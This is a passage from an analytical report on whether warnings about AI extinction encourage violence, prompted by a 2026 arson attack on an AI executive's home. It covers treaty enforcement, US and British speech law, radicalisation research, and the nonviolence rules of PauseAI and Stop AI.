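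The Security Council offers a firmer legal basis, because it can authorise force against any country to keep the peace if none of Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France vetoes it. The Council's approval would make an attack on a data centre enforcement of international law. Without it, the attack would look more like a preventive war with a narrow aim, though it would still differ from a firebombing because governments would have warned the target, offered to negotiate and explained themselves in public.

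Nuclear non-proliferation is the advocates' favourite comparison. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also on the book's website, cites as a precedent for its own opening promise the one in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars nuclear-armed members from giving the weapons to anyone or helping other countries acquire them. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine have them today, and countries held the number down without a world government. This is evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that countries can restrain a dangerous technology without a global tyranny.

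The same history also shows that a treaty can succeed without stopping every country from building nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built the bomb. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first weapon in 2006, and nobody bombed its reactors. The treaty contains no clause like Article XII. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects, reports violations to the Security Council and leaves the response to governments, which have mostly chosen sanctions and talks.

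The world has survived nine countries having nuclear weapons. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, it would not survive one failure of his proposed treaty, so the treaty would have to work far better than the nuclear non-proliferation regime it copies. That explains why MIRI wants explicit threats of force. It also means that the good record of non-proliferation only partly supports his proposal, because that record depended on tolerating some failures.

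### Could enforcement start a nuclear war?

Reviewing the book for The Spectator in *The end is nigh*, James Ball (2025) wrote that its plan "would stand a huge chance of starting a global thermonuclear war". He doubted that the great powers would trust one another's promises, or that China would stand by while the United States attacked North Korea over AI research.

In the North Korean case, Yudkowsky would have the United States and China tell the government that they were terrified, and that they would destroy its data centre with conventional weapons unless it shut the site down. He thinks North Korea would not respond with nuclear weapons, because its leaders know how that would end for them. He would go ahead even if nuclear retaliation were possible, since he does not think fear of it should let one country "shatter a setup that protects all life on Earth".

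Yudkowsky's answer assumes that China has joined the ban and helps to deliver the warning, which addresses part of James Ball's objection. The danger is greater if China or Russia refuses to join. A threat to bomb a major nuclear power is hard to believe, and if nobody believes it, it can lead to the misjudgement he wants to prevent.

A simple inequality shows how much depends on the estimate of extinction. Let *w* be the chance that a strike starts a nuclear war, *d* the share of humanity that the war would kill, and *r* the amount by which the strike lowers the chance of extinction. Counting only people alive now, the strike saves lives on average if

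*r* > *w* × *d*.

Suppose a strike has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that would kill half of humanity. On average, it would save more lives than it took only if *r*, the reduction in the chance of extinction, were more than 5 percentage points. Someone as confident as Yudkowsky that superintelligence would kill everyone could easily believe this of a strike on a site about to produce it. Someone else might think the site has a 10 per cent chance of producing superintelligence, which would then have a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. On those estimates *r* is at most 1 point, and the strike would on average kill at least five times as many people as it saved.

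Scher and colleagues write that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. That may well justify a treaty, but it does not justify every strike that the treaty would permit. Their case is stronger because a believable threat might make strikes unnecessary, and because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, a loss the inequality does not include. But governments act on imperfect intelligence. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons that turned out not to exist, and it may be harder to tell from outside what a data centre is computing than whether a country has a weapons factory.

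### What American law forbids

American law allows people to argue for an airstrike on a foreign data centre, whether or not the strike itself would be legal, just as it allows them to argue for a war. The First Amendment to the US Constitution even protects much speech in favour of crime. The most relevant exceptions here are incitement and true threats.

The test for incitement comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had told a filmed rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him under a law against advocating violence for political reform. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and held that a state may punish such advocacy only if it meets three conditions:

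- **Intent.** The speaker must aim to produce lawless action. It is not enough that a listener might take the words that way.
- **Imminence.** The crime must be about to happen. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court protected an antiwar protester who said the crowd would take the street later, because he was at most urging illegal action at some indefinite time.
- **Likelihood.** The words must be likely to produce the crime, given who is listening and where.

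On the published facts, the campaigners' warnings meet none of these conditions. Yudkowsky wrote the TIME article three years before the firebombing, and his book came out about seven months before it. He doesn't ask readers to commit a crime in either work. Sriram Krishnan said that "doomers" had "helped incite" the attack, but he was using "incite" more loosely than a court would.

*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) protects movements whose members or followers turn violent. In 1966, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began a boycott of white merchants. Charles Evers, a local leader of the civil rights organisation NAACP, told them that if they used the shops, "we're gonna break your damn neck." Activists stood outside the stores, wrote down the names of people who broke the boycott and read them aloud in church. Some of those people later suffered violence. The merchants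 sued, and a Mississippi court awarded them more than $1 million.

The Supreme Court overturned the award. Evers had used strong language in an emotional speech, but the violence came weeks or months later, and nobody had shown that he authorised it. Publicly naming people who broke the boycott was also lawful, even if the aim was to shame them. The Court added that a person is not liable merely for belonging to a group with violent members. The group must have had unlawful aims, and the person must have intended to further them. Moreno-Gama's 34 messages on PauseAI's server are far from enough to make PauseAI liable under this rule.

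Courts have disagreed about whether protest organisers can be liable for carelessness alone. At a protest led by the activist DeRay Mckesson, an unknown person threw an object that injured a Louisiana police officer. A federal appeals court let the officer sue Mckesson for negligence. In 2024 Justice Sonia Sotomayor suggested that a recent Supreme Court decision had undermined that theory of liability, and a trial judge then ruled for Mckesson.

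*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) concerned threats. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of unwanted messages to a singer, including "Die. Don't need you." Colorado convicted him without having to prove that he understood how the messages would sound. The Supreme Court held that a prosecutor must show at least recklessness, meaning that the sender knew of a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence and sent them anyway. The sender need not plan to carry out the threat. The Court explained that incitement requires a stronger intent because it is so close to ordinary political protest.

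A threat can be implied, as *Planned Parenthood v. American Coalition of Life Activists* (2002) shows. The coalition, an anti-abortion group, had published posters that called doctors "guilty" and gave their names and addresses. The posters contained no explicit threat, but gunmen had already killed three doctors who had appeared on similar posters from other activists, and a related website crossed out the names of the dead. A federal appeals court ruled by six votes to five that the posters were true threats, because doctors had learned to see such posters as threats to their lives. The dissenting judges objected that the activists had never said they or their associates would hurt anyone.

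That court's rulings bind federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. No killings have followed posters of AI researchers, so it would be harder to argue that a similar poster today is a threat. After a few such killings, the same poster could be unlawful, even if the campaigner who published it was peaceful and had no connection to the killers.

### The British offence of encouraging terrorism

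British law draws the line much earlier. Section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to publish a statement that a reasonable person would probably understand as encouraging terrorism, directly or indirectly. The publisher must intend to encourage it or be reckless about doing so. Prosecutors do not have to show that an attack was imminent or likely, or that anyone was encouraged. Praise for a past attack can be enough if the audience would infer that they should copy it. The maximum sentence is 15 years, and the Director of Public Prosecutions must approve any prosecution.

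Under this law, terrorism includes serious violence or serious property damage done for a political or ideological cause and meant to influence a government or intimidate a section of the public. An arson attack meant to frighten AI researchers into stopping their work would probably qualify. The table applies both countries' rules to six invented statements.

| Statement and setting | United States | British encouragement offence |
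|---|---|---|
| "Frontier training should be banned by treaty," in a newspaper | Lawful: a call to change the law | No: it encourages no attack |
| "The people building superintelligence are mass murderers," on a podcast | Lawful: abuse, with no threat or call to crime | Unlikely, unless the context suggests that listeners should attack them |
| "The man who burned that laboratory is a hero. We need more like him," posted online | Usually lawful: no imminent crime | Probably, if the fire was terrorism and the writer was at least reckless |
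| "Let's go in and burn it now," to an angry crowd at a laboratory door | Incitement, if the speaker means it and the crowd is likely to act | Probably, if the fire would be terrorism, though other offences may fit better |
| "Guilty," on a poster of a named researcher, after killings that followed similar posters | Possibly a true threat | Possibly, if a reasonable reader would see encouragement to attack |
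| "Go to work tomorrow and I will kill you," in a message to a named researcher | A true threat, if the sender was at least reckless | No, because the message is private; a separate law covers threats to kill |

British and American law differ most over praise for an attacker. Someone in London who called the firebombing of Altman's home heroic and urged others to copy it would risk prison, while someone in San Francisco probably would not. British prosecutors can act on a dangerous message before anyone follows it, but they and juries must distinguish encouragement from bitter commentary. A plain warning that AI may kill everyone is lawful in both countries.

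### A stricter standard for lawful speech

Most of the speech that critics dislike is lawful, so their complaint is a moral one. According to an article in RealClearMarkets, AI safety deserves serious attention, but campaigners should not create an atmosphere that "unstable people interpret as a call to arms". This is a negligence standard, under which speakers should consider the listeners they can foresee, including disturbed ones, and choose their words accordingly. American courts have been reluctant to apply such a standard to speech.

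Advocates can easily give up some language. Mowshowitz would drop "murderers", "evil" and any statement that violence is the "inevitable result" of failing to stop the laboratories. He notes that mainstream politicians say such things all the time and thinks they should stop too. Advocates can also give up dehumanising language, such as calling researchers vermin or monsters, because it adds nothing to the case for a treaty and makes a person seem like a fair target.

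A ban on naming individuals is harder to justify. Andy Masley, a writer whom Mowshowitz cites, urges care in describing particular people and draws a parallel with the way people talk about abortion. But a few executives make decisions that affect everyone, and the public cannot hold them to account without naming them. A sensible rule would permit criticism of what Altman or Amodei has said and done, but forbid publishing where they live or presenting one man's removal as the solution.

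Short deadlines are a problem because they suggest that ordinary politics is too slow, and they feed the sense of a coming apocalypse that Abrams warns about. Yet some researchers sincerely expect superintelligence within a few years, and governments need to know that to plan for it. These researchers can give a range of dates instead of a countdown and say how unsure they are, but it would be dishonest to add decades to a forecast to keep listeners calm.

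Speakers have limited control over their audience. A researcher can speak differently to a Senate committee and to a chat server full of anxious teenagers, but anyone can post a clip of the committee testimony on the server. If every public statement had to be safe for the least stable person who might hear it, doctors could not warn about pandemics and nobody could describe a war crime.

Defenders of the campaigners fear that a standard like this would soon forbid any warning that AI could end humanity. Mowshowitz quotes a critic, Shoshana Weissmann, who wrote that people "promoting the idea of AI ending humanity" were contributing to the violence and that "it has to stop". She did not distinguish careful warnings from reckless ones. Mowshowitz reasonably considers such demands especially unacceptable from a White House official, whose disapproval can carry the threat of state action. A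 rule against promoting the idea would also silence the AI executives whose warnings Platformer collected.

Mowshowitz proposes a test based on sincerity. People may say that building superintelligence would kill everyone if they think this is very likely, above about 90 per cent, or they may state whatever probability they believe. The test protects honest warnings, but such warnings can still do harm, because a sincere speaker can frighten people as much as a cynical one.

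Alarming forecasts have sometimes proved right. Yudkowsky points to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that found critical security flaws in every major operating system and browser. He says that two years earlier, people would have dismissed a prediction of such a model as fantasy. A standard that discouraged frightening claims in 2024 would have discouraged that accurate prediction. This is a strong reason to apply social pressure only to how people deliver warnings, not to what they warn about.

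Campaigners could meet a further demand, to give frightened people something lawful to do about the danger, without softening their estimates of it. By that measure, Yudkowsky's writing in 2023 was worse than its reputation for calling for airstrikes suggests. In a note two days after the TIME article, he said he did not expect governments to adopt his plan and wrote, "I expect that we all die." A reader who believed him would have concluded that only a law could prevent this and that governments would not pass it. In April 2026 he again told readers that only law could work, but he described politicians as more sensible than he had expected and spoke directly to young people who might feel tempted by violence.

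## Does alarming rhetoric cause violence?

A warning can be lawful and honest and still push somebody towards violence. People who argued about the April 2026 attack disagreed about whether warnings of extinction do this. Critics such as Nirit Weiss-Blatt think the rhetoric radicalises listeners. PauseAI thinks that people turn violent when they see no peaceful way to be heard, and that campaigns like its own therefore prevent attacks. The suspect's lawyer points to mental illness, which may lead a person to take up whatever cause is at hand. The attack may also have imitated earlier violence, especially the 2024 UnitedHealthcare killing.

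| Explanation | Who would attack | When attacks would rise | If campaigners stopped warning of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction rhetoric radicalises | People who had absorbed the warnings, including some with no history of illness or violence | After frightening messages reached more people | Fewer attacks |
| Blocked political channels radicalise | People who had tried politics and failed, or thought it pointless | After bills failed or governments suppressed protest | More attacks, if frightened people lost a peaceful outlet |
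| Mental illness finds a cause | People who were ill before they took up the cause | At times unrelated to the AI debate | About as many attacks, on other targets |
| Attackers imitate earlier attackers | People who admired or studied an earlier attacker | Soon after a widely publicised attack | Little change |

More than one explanation can be true of the same person. A man might be ill, frightened by a forecast, convinced that politics had failed and impressed by an earlier killer. If any one of these had been missing, he might not have become violent.

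### Stochastic terrorism

"Stochastic" means governed by chance. The phrase "stochastic terrorism" spread after a gunman killed six people and wounded Representative Gabrielle Giffords in Arizona in January 2011. Many commentators blamed violent political language for the shooting, but no evidence emerged that it had influenced the gunman, who was found to have schizophrenia.

The theory rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a frightening video reaches 10 million people and turns one viewer in 10 million into an attacker. The chance that at least one viewer attacks someone is

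1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent.

A tiny effect on each viewer can therefore add up to a large risk. But nobody knows how large the effect is. If the video turned one viewer in a billion into an attacker, the risk of an attack would be about 1 per cent. The video might even prevent more attacks than it caused, by leading frightened viewers to a group that forbids violence, but only the attacks it caused would make the news.

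The theory is also hard to falsify because it doesn't predict who will attack or when. Any attack seems to confirm it, and a year without attacks doesn't count against it. It also applies to far too much speech, including news reports about denied insurance claims and AI executives' own forecasts, which all reach millions of angry people. To test the theory, researchers would have to compare how often people turn violent with and without exposure to a particular message.

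### Radical opinions and radical acts

Such a comparison must separate what people think from what they do. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) describe a pyramid for each. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, through sympathisers and people who think violence for the cause is justified, to those who feel a personal duty to commit it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law, to terrorists, who attack civilians. People can skip levels, and someone can be high in one pyramid and low in the other.

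McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that 99 per cent of people with radical ideas never act on them. Their main example is jihadist terrorism. In polls, about 5 per cent of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified, which comes to about 50,000 adults in each country. Perhaps a few hundred in each had acted. Many others joined in violence without holding radical ideas, for revenge, for status or out of love for a friend already involved.

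On this scheme, someone who fears extinction and wants a treaty is only a sympathiser in the opinion pyramid, and it would be a mistake to treat that person as halfway to an attack. But the 99 per cent figure does not rule out the warnings as a cause of violence. Most smokers never get lung cancer, even though smoking causes it. The relevant comparison is between people who believe the warnings and similar people who don't.

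McCauley and Moskalenko acknowledge that lone attackers are the hardest cases for the model, because no group draws them in. They suggest two types. The "disconnected-disordered" attacker has a grievance, few social ties, mental health problems and some experience with weapons; their example is Theodore Kaczynski. The "caring-compelled" attacker is a normal, sociable person with unusually strong sympathy for victims. Clayton Waagner, who shut down American abortion clinics with anthrax threats, decided to act while holding the body of his stillborn granddaughter. If warnings of extinction can turn a healthy person violent, it is most likely through this kind of sympathy, because the predicted victims include everyone that person loves.

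### Experiments on violent language

Nathan Kalmoe, then a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, tested the effect of political language before the 2010 midterm elections. *Violent political rhetoric fuels violent attitudes* (Wadley, 2011) describes his two national surveys, of 412 and 512 adults, and a study of 384 college students. Participants read campaign advertisements in which Kalmoe had changed a few words. For example, a candidate promised to "fight" for something in one version and to "work" for it in another. Participants then said whether they agreed with statements such as "The worst politicians should get a brick through the window".

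The violent wording raised support for violence among people with aggressive personalities, such as those who agreed that they might hit someone if provoked. In the survey of 512 adults, the wording had a large effect on aggressive young adults and no significant effect on anyone else. Kalmoe later wrote that mild metaphors "multiply support for political violence" among aggressive citizens. Personality also mattered by itself. In Good Authority's *A surprising number of Americans endorse violence against the government. Here’s why* (2015), Kalmoe reported that support for violence was 32 percentage points higher among the most aggressive people than among the least aggressive.

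These results fit one part of the theory of stochastic terrorism, that a message can affect a few listeners even if it leaves most unmoved. But Kalmoe measured opinions just after people had read a text, and did not test whether anyone became more likely to act. A sample of 512 also contains few aggressive young adults, so the size of the effect on them is uncertain. And Kalmoe tested the language of fighting, whereas "AI may kill everyone" is a frightening forecast that uses no such language. Campaigners can therefore learn more from his experiments about the risk of saying "we are at war with the labs" than about the risk of mentioning extinction.

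More recent experiments found weaker effects. *A populist incitement?* (2026) reports experiments in Argentina, Czechia, Germany and Italy that tested whether populist politicians' attacks on opponents made their supporters favour violence. Attacks in general had at most a marginal effect. Uncivil attacks seemed to raise support for violence slightly, especially for severe acts such as shooting opponents.

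### The attacks on 5G masts

The panic over 5G mobile masts in 2020 is a closer parallel to the AI debate because it combined a new technology, a supposed danger to the public and real attacks. Some people believed a false theory that 5G signals caused COVID-19. *‘Corona? 5G? or both?’* reports 61 suspected arson attacks in Britain alone by 30 April.

In *Pylons ablaze*, Jolley and Paterson (2020) report an online survey of 601 British adults on 10 April 2020. They asked people how strongly they believed the theory, then showed them a news report about burning masts. Belief correlated at 0.53 with thinking the fires justified (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but at only 0.31 with willingness to do something similar. Average willingness was 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above "very unlikely". Even in a questionnaire, approving of an attack was different from being ready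 to take part.

Jolley and Paterson thought anger linked the belief to support for violence, especially in paranoid people. Each extra point of belief went with 0.44 of a point more approval of the fires, but anger accounted for only about 0.01 of that.

Each person was surveyed only once, so the study could not show that belief in the 5G theory came before approval of violence. People who already wanted to burn something might have welcomed a theory that excused it. But believers approved of violence against the thing they feared, and their belief had almost no correlation with approval of violence in general (0.03). That counts against this explanation, and is some of the best evidence that a frightening belief can shape whom people think it right to attack.

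The 5G case applies only partly to AI. The 5G theory held that powerful people were deliberately hiding a harm they were causing, while most warnings about AI describe an accident that AI companies' own leaders also say they fear. Some 5G posts also openly called for destruction, including one ending "Fire destroys all" that circulated widely from late March 2020, especially in southern Africa.

### How surveys overstate support for violence

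Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, showed how bored respondents can distort such surveys. A common question offers five answers, four of which count as support for violence. Someone who picks an answer at random therefore has an 80 per cent chance of being counted as a supporter. If nobody supported violence but 31 per cent of respondents answered at random, the survey would show about 25 per cent support (0.31 × 0.80).

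In four experiments with 4,904 people, Westwood and colleagues asked about specific crimes and checked whether respondents had understood what they read. Their median estimate of support for partisan violence was 2.9 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent in earlier work. Inattentive respondents had also inflated the links between support for violence and other traits about fourfold.

The wording of a question matters just as much. According to *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, 26.2 per cent of Americans in 2024 thought violence usually or always justifiable for at least one of 17 political aims. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* reports that when other researchers named specific acts, support was 2.4 per cent for arson and 1.7 per cent for murder. Ryan Kennedy, whose work appears in IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), used AI to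 ask people follow-up questions and also found much less support than ordinary polls suggest. Intimidation has more support. In a survey that Good Authority described, nearly 20 per cent would support sharing the location of the politician they most disliked.

Careless answers could have inflated Jolley and Paterson's correlations, since someone clicking at random would score above the minimum on both belief and willingness. But that person would also seem to approve of violence in general, which 5G believers on the whole did not, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole result. Kalmoe's comparison of the two wordings is less vulnerable to this problem because he assigned them at random, so careless people should be equally common in both groups. Careless answers could still have affected his 32-point personality gap, which did not come from random assignment.

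Even 2.9 per cent of American adults would be more than seven million people. Almost none of them will ever attack anyone, so a rise or fall in their number is little help in predicting how many attacks there will be.

### Do peaceful campaigns prevent attacks?

PauseAI's claim has some indirect support. In Kalmoe's surveys, people who doubted that elections make the government listen were 12 percentage points more supportive of violence than those with the most confidence in elections. Armaly and Enders, in *Who Supports Political Violence?*, also linked support for violence to feelings of powerlessness, though a sense of victimhood and authoritarian views predicted support more strongly.

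Studies of actual violence are more useful here. McCauley and Moskalenko review work by Donatella della Porta, who compared left-wing, right-wing, Basque and jihadist underground groups. In her account, violence grows out of escalating conflict with the police and among rival activists, particularly when peaceful activism is failing or the state suppresses it. McCauley and Moskalenko also describe a study by Bartlett, Birdwell and King of 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda and 28 radicals who had stayed nonviolent. The radicals were more likely than the terrorists to have taken part in political protest.

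That is what PauseAI would expect, but protest may not have been what kept them peaceful. They were also more likely to have jobs and to have gone to university, and a patient, sociable person may be drawn to protest and be unlikely to kill anyone whether or not they protest. In *Measuring Political Mobilization*, Moskalenko and McCauley (2009) surveyed American and Ukrainian students and the American public, and found only mixed support for the opposite theory, that activism is a "conveyor belt" to violence. In a later review, *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2026) recommend promoting nonviolent activism.

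If failing campaigns produce violence, as della Porta's work suggests, a peaceful group like PauseAI protects against it only while its members think the group might succeed. A message like Yudkowsky's in 2023, that only a law could help and that governments would probably not pass one, removes much of that protection.

### Mental illness among lone attackers

In *A False Dichotomy?* (2014), Corner and Gill compared 119 lone-actor terrorists with a matched sample of group-based terrorists. The odds of having a mental illness were 13.49 times as high for the lone actors as for the group members. Odds are the number of people with a condition divided by the number without it. If 3 in 100 group members were ill, this ratio would mean that about 29 in 100 lone actors were.

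This figure compares lone attackers with other terrorists, not with ordinary people. The difference may arise partly because groups turn away recruits who seem unstable. Mental illness is not unusually common among terrorists as a whole. *Psychopathology in Dutch women with terrorist behaviours* cites a review that put their lifetime rate of diagnosed disorders at 17 per cent, or 26 per cent with suspected cases included. *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour* concludes that the evidence does not support a general link between mental illness and terrorism, though it too finds higher rates among lone attackers.

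Corner and Gill also found that lone attackers with a mental illness were more likely than those without one to be under stress, to be facing a change in their lives, and to have a spouse or partner in a wider movement. Mental illness therefore doesn't rule out real political beliefs. In *Make out that the fellow is insane*, Silke calls mental illness a "seductive explanation" that can hide more important causes.

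The idea that an ill person would otherwise have attacked someone else is harder to test. Gill lends it some support in *Lone-actor terrorism*, where he concludes that lone attackers resemble mass murderers and that ideology is rarely their only motive. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that how an attacker happens to describe his grievance may determine whether people call him a terrorist, an assassin or a school shooter. If such a person would have attacked someone else anyway, toning down warnings about AI would protect AI executives but put others in danger.

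### Imitation

Three studies used surveys that were under way or well timed when a famous attack took place, and their results differ. *The Mangione Effect* examines opinion around the UnitedHealthcare killing. According to PsyPost, participants read about a man who beat a political opponent with a baseball bat and rated their support for him from 0 to 100. Support rose among Democrats after the arrest of Luigi Mangione, whom some people celebrated as a folk hero. *Violence against politicians drives support for political violence among (some) voters* (Nai, Van Erkel and Bos, 2025) also found that support for violence rose among some people after an attack. But *The July 2024 Trump assassination attempt was followed by lower in-group support* (2024) reports that Americans became less supportive of violence by their own side after a gunman shot at Donald Trump.

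The public's reaction to the attacker may explain the difference, since many people openly admired Mangione and hardly any prominent person praised the man who shot Trump. If that is right, the thousands who applauded the attack on Altman's home did more to encourage imitators than a campaigner who condemned it, but three cases are too few to be sure. The UnitedHealthcare killing also did not set off a broad change in opinion. UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026) describes a survey of more than 8,000 adults in which willingness to take part in political violence did not rise between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

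However, one person who admires an earlier killer can imitate the attack without any broad change in public opinion. The evidence of imitation usually comes from that person's own words.

### Fear of technology as a motive

Mauro Lubrano's *Stop the Machines* (2025) distinguishes three dimensions of grievance about technology. The material dimension concerns work and income. The ontological dimension concerns people's sense of who they are and their ties to one another and to nature. The existential dimension concerns threats to humanity's survival, and Lubrano writes that a particularly violent strain of extremism has emerged in this dimension.

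Lubrano says the apocalyptic outlook of anti-technology extremists creates urgency and helps to justify violence, which seems to support the case against extinction rhetoric. But these extremists also see all modern technology as a single "megamachine" that no law can reform. They think they are defending nature and humanity, and they act alone or in small cells to hasten the collapse of industrial society. Pause advocates may share the urgency, but they campaign for a law, which makes little sense to someone who has given up on reform.

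Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, built on Lubrano's work in a framework that the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point published in April 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structural Drivers of Political Violence* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) explains that he sorts grievances about AI into three domains: the economy, the power of states and institutions, and personal and social life. All three involve an *accountability gap*, which arises when an AI system harms someone and no identifiable person made the decision. If a program rejects a claim for benefits, for example, the people who designed it may never have heard of the claimant. Veilleux-Lepage thinks anger then shifts to people and buildings that are easy to identify, such as an executive or a data centre. He also describes a "tempo problem", in which AI spreads faster than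 laws and institutions can adapt, so people conclude that lawful complaint is useless.

He places fear of extinction in the domain of state power because it draws on the belief that governments cannot or will not stop the danger. Unlike the other grievances, such as losing a job to a machine, it concerns a harm that has not happened, so people who fear extinction depend on others' predictions. This fear can therefore motivate violence only if the threat seems credible and lawful remedies seem unavailable. The framework thus combines the rhetoric and blocked-channel explanations. It implies that campaigners who make the danger more believable should take equal care to show that politics can still deal with it.

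The accountability gap applies less well to fear of extinction. People with that fear can name the companies they blame and the executives who run them, but no court will punish anyone for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

Veilleux-Lepage did not test his theoretical framework against a dataset. He accepts that hundreds of millions of people share these anxieties and only a handful are accused of violence, so he treats grievance as necessary but not sufficient for such attacks. He published the article after the firebombing and uses the attack as an illustration, so it can't count as a successful prediction.

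### Which explanation fits the April 2026 suspect?

All four explanations fit some of what has come out about Daniel Moreno-Gama, assuming the allegations against him are true. His writings about extinction are weaker evidence for the rhetoric explanation than they look, because a man who attacks an AI executive will usually give a reason to do with AI, whatever drove him to violence.

Suppose that the rhetoric and illness explanations start out equally likely, that an attacker radicalised by rhetoric would certainly write about extinction, and that an ill man fixated on AI would do so 80 per cent of the time. Finding a document about extinction then raises the probability of the rhetoric explanation from 50 per cent to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.8), or about 56 per cent.

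His lawyer's account of acute psychosis doesn't establish whether his illness or his fear of AI came first. He was posting against AI long before he began seeing a psychiatrist, but an illness can begin well before treatment. If the fear came first, illness may have led him to act on it, but if he was already ill, the illness may have caused the fear or made it unbearable.

His time on PauseAI's server is a poor test of whether peaceful campaigning keeps people from turning to violence because, according to the group, he never took part in its campaigns. No one has pointed to a failed bill or a suppressed protest that preceded his decision, either.

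The main evidence for imitation is his reported call for "Luigi-ing" technology executives. Imitation would help explain why he targeted a chief executive, and perhaps why he thought a lone attacker could achieve something, but not why he chose AI over health insurance.

Any of these things caused the attack only if he would not have attacked without it, and nobody can observe what he would have done. The public also knows about him only because he attacked. Thousands of people have read the same warnings, many are ill, and some admire Mangione. Without knowing how often such people stay peaceful, nobody can tell which of these things mattered.

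### What data could decide between them?

Counting attacks to test whether rhetoric causes violence would take far too long. If attacks averaged one a year and a change in public rhetoric doubled the rate, researchers would need about 68 attacks in all to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of statistical significance. That would take about 23 years of observation before the change and 23 years after it.

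Experiments could give quicker answers about opinions. Researchers could randomly assign people to see warnings about AI that differ in how certain the speaker is, whether they call anyone a murderer and whether they suggest something lawful to do. Another group could see a warning about job losses for comparison. Like Westwood and colleagues, the researchers should ask about specific crimes and check that participants are paying attention. To detect a rise in support for arson from 2.4 to 3.4 per cent, a study would need about 4,400 people in each group, more than eight times as many as in Kalmoe's largest survey.

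Researchers could study behaviour by comparing people who made credible threats with people from the same forums who held the same beliefs but threatened nobody. If the two groups had read equally alarming material but differed in mental health, that would support the illness explanation. If the peaceful members had more often joined a campaign, that would support PauseAI's claim, although calmer people may simply be more likely to join.

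The dates of threats would also help identify their causes, if security firms published actual counts and separated threats over extinction from those over other grievances. A rise after a famous attack would suggest imitation, while a rise after the defeat of an AI bill would suggest that people turn to threats when they think political routes are closed. Researchers should say in advance which events they will examine, because almost any rise in threats follows something alarming.

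If Moreno-Gama goes to trial, the evidence may also clarify the order of events. Medical records could show when he became ill, and his messages could show when he began writing about violence and what he had been reading by then.

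## What have campaign groups done to keep violence out?

Campaign groups have had to choose their precautions without knowing what drives people to attack AI companies, which researchers may need decades to establish. PauseAI forbids all law-breaking, while Stop AI breaks the law openly but forbids violence. Both groups had these policies before the April 2026 attack, and neither announced a new rule in its statement about it.

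### PauseAI's rules

Anyone who joins a PauseAI protest promises to follow a code of conduct that bans physical and verbal aggression. Protesters must obey the law and are told to report threatening behaviour to the organisers or the police. One rule, "Action over doom", commits them to talk about solutions. The group counts damage to property as violence, and its protesters may not block a street or stop anyone from going to work.

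A second PauseAI code covers the group's events and online forums, and bans threats and the sharing of private information to threaten someone. PauseAI can respond with anything from a friendly reminder to a permanent ban or a report to the authorities. Moderators must pass serious concerns to a safeguarding officer, who decides whether to call the police and keeps a written record. PauseAI wrote this procedure mainly to protect its participants, especially children, from abuse. But some of the warning signs it lists, such as distress or "sudden changes in behaviour", might also appear in someone planning an attack.

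PauseAI US makes its volunteers sign an agreement to obey the law and remain nonviolent. It said in a November 2025 statement that it inspects protest signs and rejects any with words or images, such as blood, that could suggest violence. It consults the authorities and the building's security staff about each protest, and one volunteer makes sure nobody blocks the pavement. Elmore told Goldman that the group vets volunteers and tightly controls its messaging to avoid association with extreme views.

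This vetting applies only to people who want to do something for the group. Moreno-Gama only posted on a server that anyone could join. Elmore said that he "didn't get any further in onboarding", so nobody had reason to interview him.

### The split over blockades

On 12 February 2024, PauseAI US held a protest at OpenAI together with Sam Kirchner, who was then organising under the name No AGI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people at most mental tasks.) Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to chain themselves to the company's doors. Elmore would not allow it, and the two men founded Stop AI. In a press release that year, which WIRED quotes, Kirchner said that PauseAI might look radical to "AI people and techies" but did not look radical to the general public.

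Stop AI calls itself "a non-violent civil resistance organization". Its founders drew on a 1973 book by the political scientist Gene Sharp, whose list of nonviolent methods includes sit-ins, obstruction and deliberately going to prison. On 22 February 2025, members chained and padlocked OpenAI's front door and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), police told them they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. When they refused, officers cited them and cut the chain.

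In June 2026 a jury convicted one of them, the retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespassing, interfering with a business and two other offences. She went to jail on 14 August, for two weeks according to Democracy Now! and for seven days according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026). That month, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before police removed them (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

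PauseAI's rule is simpler to apply because its organisers never have to decide which crimes are acceptable. A chained door can also be dangerous in a fire, and PauseAI US specifically objected to blocking people's way out. Stop AI's founders thought lawful protest was too easy to ignore. Its members act in public and wait for the police, unlike someone who throws a firebomb at night and runs away. Kaufmyn said before her trial that she was "willing to accept the consequences", according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026).

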